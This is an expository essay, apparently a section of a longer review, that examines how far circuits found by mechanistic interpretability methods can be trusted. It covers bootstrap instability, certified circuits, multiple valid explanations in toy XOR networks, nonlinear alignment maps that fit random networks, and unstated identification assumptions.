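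The method's settings can affect the resulting circuit even more than the data does. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings for the greater-than task in the instruction-trained Llama. Changing how the method combined scores and which replacement activations it used gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. The reported sizes imply that one circuit had 10 edges, the other had 28, and they shared three. The two circuits gave a different answer from the model on almost the same share of inputs (20% and 19%), so faithfulness gives little reason to prefer either.

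Some of the other circuits were so poor that their instability is not surprising, and hardly anyone would offer them as explanations. For indirect objects in the same model, all seven combinations gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

As a tentative standard, Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their own study falls well short of this. But a fixed threshold has the same weakness as any score without a baseline. If two circuits each contain a random fraction f of the network's edges, their expected overlap is about

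f / (2 − f).

Two random circuits have an expected overlap, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, of about 0.005 if each contains 1% of the model's edges, but about 0.82 if each contains 90%. Large random circuits would therefore pass a test that only requires high overlap, so researchers should compare the overlap with what circuits of the same size would have by chance.

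### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the unstable parts of a circuit instead of just measuring the instability. Their method works with any algorithm that finds circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 runs), and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
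3. Keep a component if the counts show, after a correction for multiple tests, that its selection rate is above a threshold τ, such as 95%.
4. Leave out components that the algorithm selects less consistently.

A short argument gives the guarantee. Changing an example can affect a run only if the run keeps that example. If someone edits r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability p^r, so the edits can change a component's selection rate by at most 1 − p^r. A component that started above τ still has a majority if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5, which means that r can be at most

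log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a limit of one edit to a dataset of 50 images. For tasks in GPT-2 small, the limits ranged from 8 to 59 edits.

According to the theorem, a component in the certified circuit stays there after any permitted edit, but the proof shows only that it keeps its majority. Suppose the algorithm always selects a component unless one odd image is present. Replacing an ordinary image with the odd one lowers the selection rate from 100% to 60%. The component keeps its majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so it drops out of the certified circuit.

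The limit of one edit is also small compared with ordinary sampling variation, since a bootstrap sample of 50 images typically leaves out 18 of them. The limits for GPT-2 are much higher, but most require deleting 99% of the prompts in each run. The paper describes 100 training prompts per task. If the runs used only those prompts, each run kept one prompt on average, and about 37% of the runs kept none.

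The certified circuits were smaller than the uncertified ones and at least as accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits scored 95% with 34% of the components, while the uncertified ones scored 83% with 70%. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, both circuits scored 100% on ordinary prompts, but the certified one used 13% of the edges instead of 30%.

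The accuracy figures for images do not measure faithfulness. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits cannot have been reproducing the network's behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not changes to the algorithm, its settings or the network's training run. A stable circuit can still be wrong, since an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

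### Two pathways to one output

Even a stable and completely faithful circuit may be only one of several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

To test a circuit, the researcher sets the units outside it to 0. The output still equals X when the circuit contains A alone, B alone, or both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

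Testing the three circuits on more inputs cannot distinguish between them. An interval for each circuit's error would shrink towards zero, but the Bayes factor between any two circuits would stay at exactly 1. A researcher who started by giving the three circuits equal probability would still assign each a probability of one third after a million inputs.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the circuit that contains both units, A and B, but doesn't decide between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any prior that treats the two units alike gives these two circuits equal probability.

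Interventions on A do break the tie:

| Input X | Intervention | Network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts every output. If at least one candidate correctly predicts the output of every intervention, adding interventions cannot enlarge the set of perfect explanations.

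Whether the tie matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the three circuits predicts the output on ordinary inputs, but deleting only A to remove the behaviour leaves the output unchanged.

### How many explanations fit a small network

Researchers cannot list every possible explanation of a language model, but they can come closer in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

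A search through all the possible circuits found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each unit in these circuits could then be interpreted as any logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might implement it. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0. They tested two algorithms by interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from a run on another input and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed every intervention, and together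 they matched the network in 159 ways.

Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between an algorithm and the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

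The counts somewhat overstate the variety, because a perfect circuit with one harmless extra edge counts as a second circuit. Many of the 85 may therefore differ only slightly. Two different algorithms also passed every intervention, which is more worrying because they are different explanations of what the network computes. Preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

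These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large language models. But they also found it in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

The problem gets worse if researchers allow very flexible explanations. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, they need an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies use linear maps, but the general theory, causal abstraction, also permits nonlinear ones.

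Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and produce new activations that lead to the required output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

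Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights and tested the maps on the indirect object task. After an interchange intervention, the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction 100% of the time, although a random network cannot do the task. An interval around that 100% could be extremely narrow without making it any more believable that the network implements the algorithm.

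Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but a linear map may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one. However, they found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests a partial answer: a researcher could report how complex the map has to be and compare this with the complexity needed for a randomised network.

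### Ten papers and their assumptions

A causal claim about a network depends on conditions that a high score does not test. In the two-pathway example, the claim that A alone produces the output assumes that no other pathway can produce it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call such conditions identification assumptions and want every paper that makes causal claims to list them, as economists already expect of one another.

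Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind circuits found by patching. The circuit must contain every pathway that matters, the patch must not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the score must capture the behaviour in question.

One review of ten well-known interpretability papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects, found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not state any. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the score from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two were mainly critiques of interpretability methods.

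The audit is small. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. They also make at least one factual error, writing that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads when the circuit has 26.

A larger check of 30 papers adds little. Two coders again found no paper with a dedicated section, but they had only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract would rarely show whether the full paper has one. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

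Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on these counts. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that such lists could become a formality. Testing an assumption is the most useful requirement because it can lead to an experiment that authors would not otherwise have run.

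### How far better statistics and interventions can help

Defenders of better statistics can fairly reply that statistical methods revealed the instability. The bootstrap showed that circuits vary, and splitting data by response exposes a probe that only recognises responses from its training data. Neither method takes much computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, bootstrap samples can reuse stored activations. Anani and colleagues needed only about 2.4 times the usual running time for 1,000 runs, because they stored intermediate results.

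More data and better estimates can also reduce some of the instability. Méloux and colleagues point out that part of the variation between circuits may come from small samples or from the gradient approximation. Unstable circuits are therefore not proof that several explanations fit equally well.

When several explanations fit equally well, researchers need new interventions or a good reason to restrict which explanations they allow. Interventions settled the two-pathway example, but they could not distinguish two algorithms for XOR, which both passed every interchange intervention. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding such interventions as an open problem and recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking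 one.

A researcher can at least use the rival circuits to choose the next experiment. For the two Llama circuits that share three edges, the researcher could ablate the 25 edges found only in the larger circuit and, separately, the seven found only in the smaller one. If the first ablation damages the behaviour and the second does not, that is evidence against the smaller circuit. If neither does any damage, each set may be able to compensate for the other, and the researcher should ablate both together.
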